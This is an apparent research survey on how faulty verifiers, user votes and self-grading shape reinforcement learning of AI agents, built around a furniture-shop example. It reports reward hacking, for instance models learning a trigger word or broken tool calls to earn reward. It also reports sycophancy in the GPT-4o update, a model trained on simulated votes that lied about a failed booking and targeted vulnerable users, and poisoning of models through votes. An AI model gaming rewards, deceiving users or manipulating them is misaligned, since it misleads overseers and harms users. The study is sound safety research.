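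Two verifiers with the same error rates can train an agent differently. Suppose each has a 20% chance of rejecting a good attempt and a 20% chance of accepting a bad one. With the first verifier, a single random draw decides whether every attempt in a group is misjudged, so the agent gets the correct signal 80% of the time and its opposite 20% of the time. With the second, one draw decides whether all the good attempts are rejected and a separate draw decides whether all the bad ones are accepted. The signal is then correct 64% of the time and reversed 4% of the time. In the remaining 32%, all attempts earn the same reward and the agent learns nothing. The average signal is 0.6 of the correct one in both cases, but the second verifier reverses it much less often.

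Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems with whole-group reversals. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average test score stayed within one percentage point of the score from clean training. It was two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at the 20% rate the uncertainty range ran from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

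*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found similar tolerance in mathematics with PPO. When rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on a standard set of 500 competition problems still rose from about 5% to 72.0%. With clean rewards, it reached 75.9%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

The results of Plesner and colleagues suggest that reversing individual verdicts within a group does harm learning, although Lv and colleagues argued that it hardly counts as noise because it only makes correct rewards sparser. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues' model had a best score of 0.864 when they reversed individual attempts and 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, against 0.900 without noise. Scattered errors can scramble the ranking within a group without exactly reversing it. The comparison rests on only two runs with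 scattered errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Mistakes an agent can learn to cause

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the mistakes at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) chose them by rule instead. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and not on the question or the wording. The error rates for right and wrong answers then stay constant during training. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as a keyword, so its rate can change when the agent produces that feature more or less often.

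They used arithmetic problems that each involved adding and subtracting a short chain of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program could check every answer exactly, so they could track both true accuracy and the faulty verifier's reward. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per update.

Some of the faulty verifiers accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones at random. Others followed a rule. One rejected right answers that contained a common formula marker, one accepted answers within 10% of the right value, and one accepted any reply that contained a chosen word. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training.

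| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Typical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Steady learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
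| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the format that triggered them and then received correct feedback. Even when the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so that its false negative rate began close to 100%, learning was only delayed longer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the program identifying the language. In both cases the false negative rate fell quickly and arithmetic improved.

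When a verifier rejects everything on one subject, the agent has no such workaround. Egashira and colleagues point out that the agent's performance on that subject can then at best plateau. In the furniture shop, a script that failed every conversation about sofas would teach the agent nothing about sofas, however the agent phrased its replies.

Systematic false positives did more damage because the models could earn reward by learning to produce them. With the 10% tolerance, almost every wrong answer was passing by about update 50, so nearly all attempts earned the same full reward and learning stalled. With "Certainly", the model started its answers with the word but still mostly calculated properly, so its performance plateaued well above zero.

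With "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to its usual calculation. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such reply gave about −33.05. The verifier fully rewarded this, so training replaced a method that sometimes worked with one that almost never did.

These patterns held across three random seeds and also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The task is narrow and the researchers wrote the errors by hand, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen but not how often natural verifiers cause it.

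### Why some triggers take over

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between triggers by two quantities they can measure before training. One is how often the trigger appears in the untrained model's replies. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether replies containing the trigger tend to be better or worse than others. To compute it, they score every reply with the perfect verifier, convert the scores into GRPO advantages, and average the advantages over the replies that contain the trigger:

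C(trigger) = average true advantage of the replies that contain it

Suppose two of four attempts at a problem are right and two are wrong. If the scoring is accurate, the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase's conditional advantage is the average advantage of the attempts that contain it. If a phrase appears in both right attempts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If it appears in one right attempt and both wrong ones, it is about −0.33. Rewarding the first phrase also favours good arithmetic to some extent, while rewarding the second works against it.

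They tested this with 51 three-word phrases, training a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's replies. Four of them show how the two quantities interact:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
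| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The top two phrases, "reason step by" and "Let me verify", have almost the same conditional advantage, but only rewarding the first ruined the model, which repeated its instructions over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had no effect because it started out rarer and disappeared before it could spread. The two phrases with positive conditional advantage spread even when they started out rare, because they appeared alongside correct calculations, and both led to plateaus.

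Frequency probably matters because the benefit of cheating shrinks as the model's accuracy improves. A reply with the trigger always earns 1, while an ordinary reply earns 1 only when it is right. When accuracy is 20%, the trigger adds 0.8 to the average reward, but at 90% it adds only 0.1. A rare trigger may therefore lose most of its benefit before it can spread. Results with less reliable triggers fit this account. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, the collapse was no longer complete, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 updates. When it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it.

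A verifier's initial error rate does not show how much its mistakes will harm training. Egashira and colleagues took a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the right value and changed it to accept near misses on only one side. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, yet training with it ended worse, especially for OLMo. The original verifier rewarded errors in both directions, which roughly balanced, whereas the one-sided verifier's false rewards probably all pushed the model the same way, towards either overestimating or underestimating.

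The danger also depends on the model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that made the other models collapse did not harm it. But it collapsed under most settings of the near-miss verifier, which had caused only plateaus in the others. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so it had many more chances to collect false rewards. A verifier's safety with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe with another.

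With a perfect verifier on one update in ten, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Stopping the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier on every second update, and even then, in most cases, the models kept using the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### J changes as the agent learns

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if we note that FP and FN in the equation are the verifier's error rates on the agent's current outputs. Rad and colleagues note that these rates may drift, but they held them fixed in their experiments, whereas systematic errors cause the rates to change.

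Suppose the furniture shop's script, which passes every reply mentioning the returns policy, also rejects 10% of good replies. At launch, only 5% of bad replies mention the policy, so J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. Months later, the agent mentions the policy in 95% of its bad replies. If the script still rejects 10% of good replies, J is now −0.05, even though nobody has changed the script. The shop's original measurement was correct at launch but no longer applies because the agent's replies have changed.

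Changes in J explain the plateaus well but only partly explain the "python" collapse. The verifier in that experiment never rejected a right answer, so J was 1 − FP and could not fall below zero. At J = 0 the equation predicts no change in accuracy, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from about 20% before training to 0.6%. The equation compares right answers with the average wrong answer, so it does not separate out the wrong answers that always pass. GRPO gives those answers the same reward as right ones.

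Rad and colleagues also show that when several right answers compete, the one that is most common at the start tends to crowd out the others. The same mathematics should apply to a wrong answer that always passes. If Python-like replies spread faster than correct calculations early in training, they can crowd those calculations out even though both earn full marks. This is an inference from the theory, and no experiment has isolated the effect.

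*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tests whether starting averages decide the outcome. In its setup, a model must judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No checker can fully confirm the answer "correct", so that answer always receives a fixed reward, b. When the program is buggy, the model can bluff by calling it correct and receive b every time, or it can attempt a counterexample and receive a larger reward, r, if the attempt succeeds. If a share s of attempts succeed, their average reward is s·r, so to a first approximation honesty should grow when s·r/b is above 1.

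An experiment using logic puzzles with the same structure set this ratio to 0.95, so that bluffing earned slightly more at first, and compared two rewards. One rewarded an attempt only if the checker accepted it. The other rewarded attempts at random, with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Average rewards were identical at the start, but all four runs with random rewards collapsed into bluffing. The four runs with the checker also fell at first, then recovered until the model gave the honest verdict 68% to 85% of the time. Under the checker, better attempts earned more, so the model's success rate rose and pushed the ratio above 1 before bluffing had replaced the attempts.

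Bottman and Oblomkov also found that even when honesty earns more reward, it can fall at first and then recover. The model is also rewarded for answering "correct" on programs that really are correct, so it gives that answer more often on all programs until it learns which ones are correct. In the runs on code, honesty dropped nearly to zero before it rose again. Raising the reward for counterexamples had a drawback, since at a ratio of 3 both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A team monitoring a live loop would need to track the success rate of honest attempts, because accuracy alone can look much the same at the start of a recovery and at the start of a collapse.

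### Outcomes across the literature

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Their comparison of training outcomes includes these examples:

| Kind of error | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals, with a KL penalty and no clipping | Lower final accuracy | Losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model |
| A rule-based checker's natural false negatives | Delay, then lower final accuracy | 51.8, against 54.5 after repair |
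| Answer keys containing the model's own mistakes | Steady loss as the share of wrong keys rises | 9.0 points lower when all keys came from such mistakes |
| Incomplete unit tests | Inflated training reward, little real effect | Training reward up 8.4 points, held-out accuracy nearly unchanged |
| A judge that accepts stock opening phrases | Collapse | 94% of replies became "Thought Process:" |
| An evaluator the model can overwrite | Early cheating fades, returns, then collapse | 99.9% of attempts cheated |

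*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on programming tests that let some wrong solutions through with training on repaired tests. The share of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat, and both models improved on their starting point, which is reassuring about at least one natural kind of false positive. Each faulty test accepted its own wrong solutions, so probably no single trick would work across many problems, whereas a stock phrase that fools a judge works on every question.

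The effect of wrong answer keys falls between slowing learning and reversing it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used keys taken from the model's own errors. On a question with such a key, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts a mistake the model already tends to make, so J is negative for that question even if its average over all questions is positive. The model earned 149% more reward than with correct keys, but its accuracy on new problems suffered. Accuracy did not come close to collapsing, perhaps because memorising a wrong answer to one question has little effect on answers to others. Gupta and Joshi also report that about a sixth of the supposedly wrong keys were right.

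This distinction explains much of the apparent disagreement over whether noisy rewards are harmless or destructive. The experiments that found them harmless mostly reversed verdicts at random, while those that found them destructive used errors that matched the model's existing tendencies.

J does not predict every result. Lv and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rewards reversed, which gives a J of 0.4 and should only have slowed learning. Instead, the model's accuracy fell to zero, while Qwen models tolerated 40% reversed. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds, across a wider set of tasks, that noisy rewards work mainly where the model already suits the task. Neither explanation predicts how much noise a particular model can tolerate.

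Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on competition problems even when trained with random rewards, where J is zero, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers still disagree about why Qwen improved. The clipping in the update rule may amplify habits the model already has, the model may have seen the test problems before, or strong models may improve under almost any training.

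Such gains can be misleading. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for phrases such as "first, I need to" and never checked its answers. The model reached 70.2% on the competition problems, nearly as high as with correct rewards, so a team that stopped training there would have concluded that the reward worked. Performance then declined because the model kept reconsidering its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

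Learned judges also did worse than their accuracy might suggest. In one study in the synthesis, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than when it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Plesner and colleagues trained one model with a 4-billion-parameter judge and another with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Each judge accepted more than 90% of the correct outputs from the model it trained. The model with the larger judge reached a best test score of 0.871, while the other peaked at 0.704 and then declined even as its judge gave it higher and higher scores.

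Chance also plays a part. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs on mathematics problems with the same kind of judge. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty replies that the judge accepted. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a successful trial run does not guarantee that the next will be safe.

All this evidence applies only indirectly to deployed agents. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that work through long tasks with tools, only audits of how those verifiers can fail.

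## What goes wrong when users supply the feedback?

Customers are the cheapest people the furniture shop could use to check the agent's work, and often the only ones who know whether a problem was solved. But even if they are all honest, their feedback is biased, because few of them vote, those who do tend to favour agreeable replies, and they can react only to what the agent did.

### Few people vote

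*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

A scarcity of votes alone would only slow learning. If the shop's agent has 10,000 conversations a day and customers vote on 0.6% of them, the shop collects 60 votes. When about 70% of votes are positive, the daily percentage typically varies by six points either way by chance. Reducing that variation to one point takes about five weeks of votes.

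Waiting for more votes doesn't help if voters differ from everyone else. Satisfied and dissatisfied users click a feedback button more often than neutral ones, according to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025). Suppose that 1,000 of the shop's customers are delighted, 8,500 are mildly annoyed and 500 are furious. If 5% of the delighted and furious customers vote, but only 0.2% of the mildly annoyed do, the shop gets 50 thumbs up and 42 thumbs down, even though nine in ten customers were unhappy.

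Votes can also miss the worst failures. In user tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), people readily used the thumbs buttons to report an unhelpful answer. But when an answer was potentially harmful, some looked first for another way to report it, especially if they thought the buttons were only for voting.

Other signals are skewed in different directions. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of the developers' follow-up messages. It detected sentiment in about 8% of turns, and negative turns outnumbered positive ones seven to one. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) counted 1.44 upvotes for every downvote on a public website where an AI system reviews research papers. The products differ, but the way the feedback was collected may explain part of the gap. A developer who wants a better answer has to write what was wrong with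 the last one, while a satisfied developer can move on without commenting.

### Agreeable answers win votes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment, and people often like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that in two experiments on personal conflicts, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more.

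In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, accuracy was 81.9% with instructions to be objective, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% with strongly sycophantic ones. They then assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others to get feedback from one on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, though the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

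However, the flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the plain one. This suggests that an ordinary model already gets most of the approval that agreeableness can bring, and that users mainly vote against disagreement. But with about 50 people per version, the studies could have missed a small preference for flattery, and a loop that trains on millions of votes can exploit preferences too small for such a study to detect.

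Real users' votes show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs, or for the user handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model.

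Approval fell well below average when users had acted on the model's advice and showed signs of regret, but it stayed above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs. So votes can reflect a harm only once the user has noticed it. The data do not show how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who vote are not typical of all users.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on such preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that biased human judgments tilt the reward towards agreement, and finds that the measured tilt predicts which way a model's behaviour drifts. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open model families after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models already had at least 92% of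 the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models give in to a user's objection at every stage after pre-training, but rarely before. Both studies cover training before release, so they don't show what live votes do, but they suggest that a deployed loop starts from a model that already agrees too readily. That matters because, in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, habits that earned false rewards spread more easily when they were common from the start.

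### Nobody rates the reply the agent didn't give

A user's vote on a refund doesn't show how they would have rated a replacement, so an agent that wrongly stops using a reply tends not to try it again.

Cursor's code-completion tool, Tab, has this problem in a simple form. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should show a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

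Training with a more elaborate version of this reward produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Together, these figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones, which was the aim. But if the model wrongly estimates p at 20% for some kind of suggestion, it stops showing that kind, so programmers can't correct the estimate by accepting one.

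Customers can also disappear from the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform with two groups of users, where people who receive no recommendation leave and newcomers tend to resemble those who stayed. One group shrinks to 8.9% of users, and those who remain in either group already liked what the platform offered. In the furniture shop, satisfaction could rise month after month because the customers the agent serves badly have gone elsewhere.

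### How much weight votes can bear

Developers rarely train on votes alone. They combine votes with other rewards, and the weights decide which answer wins. Suppose a customer asks whether a cheap sofa will survive three large dogs. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the shop's main reward, which measures accuracy and usefulness, but only 0.4 on votes. A flattering answer, which praises the customer's taste and says the sofa will be fine, scores 0.6 and 1.0. If w is the share of the weight that goes to votes, the totals are

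honest: 1.0(1 − w) + 0.4w = 1 − 0.6w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 1.0w = 0.6 + 0.4w

| Weight on votes | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Above 40%, the flattering answer scores higher. The change can be abrupt because GRPO often divides advantages by the standard deviation of the scores. In a group with equal numbers of the two answers, the advantages are 1 and −1 however small the difference in score. Training therefore favours honesty as strongly at 39% as at zero, but at 41% it favours flattery just as strongly.

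Two changes that are harmless separately can also combine to make dishonest answers earn more than honest ones. Suppose the main reward has a weight of 70 and votes have a weight of 30, so honest answers earn more. The shop then adds a reward, with a weight of 20, for customers who come back the next day, and it happens to favour the same answers as the votes. With the main reward alone, the new reward would have 22% of the total weight, but the new reward and the votes together have 42%.

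In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages users would heart. Users heart about one message in a thousand. Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts, live test | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
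|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Saying goodbye became a reward hack. People often give a heart to close a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished chatting. The trade-off was gradual, presumably because each request has its own tipping point.

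The problem arose because hearts were an imperfect proxy, not because the predictor was inaccurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. The predictor also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data hardly changed this, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

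### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind happened in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published neither the weights nor a test that separates the changes, so how much the votes contributed is uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT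 users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, report that staff who examined the update concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

The update went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it looked for | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Ability in maths, coding and chat; personality | Generally good results, but no test tracked sycophancy |
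| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes topics | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Hands-on trials by experts | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Votes, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI then had to choose between good test results and the testers' subjective doubts. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Users' thumbs ratings had served both as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test. A model that had learned to win votes was likely to do well in a test that counted them, and better statistics would not have changed that.

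The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that three employees described an internal chat channel set up to discuss its sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

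The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. It restored a version from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
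- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its offline tests and A/B experiments.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if people eventually tire of flattery, but return visits are a poor measure of long-term satisfaction. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the sycophantic version. In October 2025, after the company had released a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new model was not connecting with users and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily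 use by 5%. Fortune (2026) reported that users who still preferred GPT-4o protested when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, by which time it had perhaps 100,000 daily users.

### Cursor's live training

In March 2026 Cursor described a much faster loop for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens, or word fragments, from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and training uses them to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then runs its test suites on the new version and deploys it if it doesn't perform significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained.

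In A/B tests, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often after this training, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but it is harder to improve the first two measures by flattering users than it is to get a thumbs-up that way.

The loop also produced two reward hacks. One involved invalid tool calls. The team at first discarded any example that contained one, so Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. This probably happened because each update made ordinary failed attempts less likely but didn't do the same to broken calls, which never entered the training data. The team fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

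In the second, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits.

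Both hacks resulted from missing feedback. The reward covered edits and valid tool calls, and training moved the model towards behaviour that the reward did not cover.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can have a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and complain when they can't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

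The GPT-4o case is a direct counterexample, since users in the A/B test liked the worse model. Users exposed the problem within days of the launch through public complaints, although the votes had favored that model.

Even Cursor's own examples give the claim limited support. The team noticed the clarifying questions through a falling edit rate, which it tracked separately from the reward. Jackson and colleagues also make their argument conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want", and a reward hack is a reason to doubt that it does.

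The claim is more plausible for code than for advice. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, and by then a bad edit may have broken something. A person told that their business idea is brilliant may not find out otherwise for a year. Sharma and colleagues' results fit this, since approval dropped where users showed regret but stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs. Users will also never report some harms, such as the furniture agent's refunds for undamaged chairs.

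Training without live users can also produce reward hacking. In May 2026, Cursor reported that training a later version, Composer 2.5, on large numbers of artificial coding tasks had led to unexpected reward hacking. Automatic tests supplied the reward in that training.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, some researchers had warned that user votes could teach a model worse things than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained open model, on votes from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the current model held conversations, the simulated users voted, and a training method designed for separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels produced the next model.

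Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Honest reports of the error tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted to hear that. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

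In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting gullible and dependent, and hinted at these traits in their background descriptions. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It earned the most reward by giving each group what that group voted for. This targeting makes the harm hard to detect, because a failure that affects one user in fifty barely changes an average. The model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

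The remedies tested had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on those standard tests. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful often helped. In the booking task, though, the model replaced the lie with a subtler tactic, talking users out of the trip, which the second model did not judge harmful.

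The study's main weakness is that researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including those who rewarded harmful advice. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic and say their results matter if at least a small fraction of real people vote this way. Later evidence makes that more plausible, because the votes Sharma and colleagues studied came from real people and leaned the same way. However, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Neither their study nor the accounts of the GPT-4o update show a live product learning to single out vulnerable users.

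### When a few users vote to steer

When users share a model, one user's votes can also affect the responses everyone else receives. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed this in experiments with small open models. A person with an ordinary account, using only prompts and votes, could teach false claims to a model later trained on those votes. The trained model repeated invented facts and fake financial news in new conversations, and wrote less secure code. Its general abilities hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the tampering.

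A few hundred hostile interactions were enough to poison the model. In one of the main experiments they made up a tenth of the training data, a share that one person could hardly reach in a service with millions of voters. But Hillel and colleagues cite research in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so having many honest voters may protect a model less than expected. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had earlier found that as few as a hundred examples could plant a hidden trigger when the attacker could write them directly.

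People who know how a system combines votes can distort the result without malice, by exaggerating to pull it towards their own taste. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a problem of voting rules and proposes a way of combining judgments that limits what anyone gains by misreporting, without paying people to be truthful. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that a platform can defend against misreporting by changing how it collects votes.

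The simplest limit is to cap how much one person's votes count. Suppose 400 of the shop's customers each vote once on whether the agent should offer refunds first, and 160 are in favour. A reseller who profits from refunds then casts 200 votes in favour. Support is 60% if the shop counts every vote, but about 40% if it counts each account once. The reseller could open more accounts, so the shop might accept votes only from customers with a completed order. It could also ask for votes on randomly chosen conversations, which makes it harder for people to target their votes and reduces the bias from who chooses to vote.

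Filters can also remove suspicious examples. The 2023 study found that discarding the examples a model fitted worst removed many of the poisoned ones, along with a moderate amount of ordinary data. A rule that discounts unusual votes also discounts those of the few customers who have found a real fault, so somebody at the shop would have to read those conversations before discarding them. None of these limits protects an agent's stored memories, which an attacker may be able to corrupt without voting.

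## What happens when an agent learns from its own judgments?

Few customers vote, and those who do often reward flattery, so the furniture shop could let the agent grade its own replies. This feedback is easy to collect and covers every conversation. But the same network writes and grades the replies, so it is likely to repeat a reply's mistake when grading it.

### Three kinds of self-generated reward

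In a majority vote, the model answers the same question several times and a script treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it earn 1 and the rest earn 0. This only works when a script can compare answers, as it can with numbers.

A confidence reward comes from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions. One, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's prediction for each next word is from giving every possible word an equal chance. Others reward low entropy or multiply the probabilities of all the words in the answer.

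The model can also judge its own replies, including in open-ended work such as calming an angry customer. But Yang, Fu and colleagues warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that a judge's score is still a proxy, and that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

### How a vote amplifies the leading answer

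Suppose the agent must decide whether a sofa is still within its returns period, and it answers correctly with probability p. It answers three times and takes the majority. In the next round, the agent is right exactly as often as that majority was:

p(next) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The first term is the chance that all three answers are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The table shows one agent that starts at 40% and another that starts at 60%. Its last column gives the average share of answers that agree with the majority, which is the reward the agent gives itself.

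| Round | Right, from 40% | Right, from 60% | Self-reward, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 35% | 65% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 28% | 72% | 0.80 |
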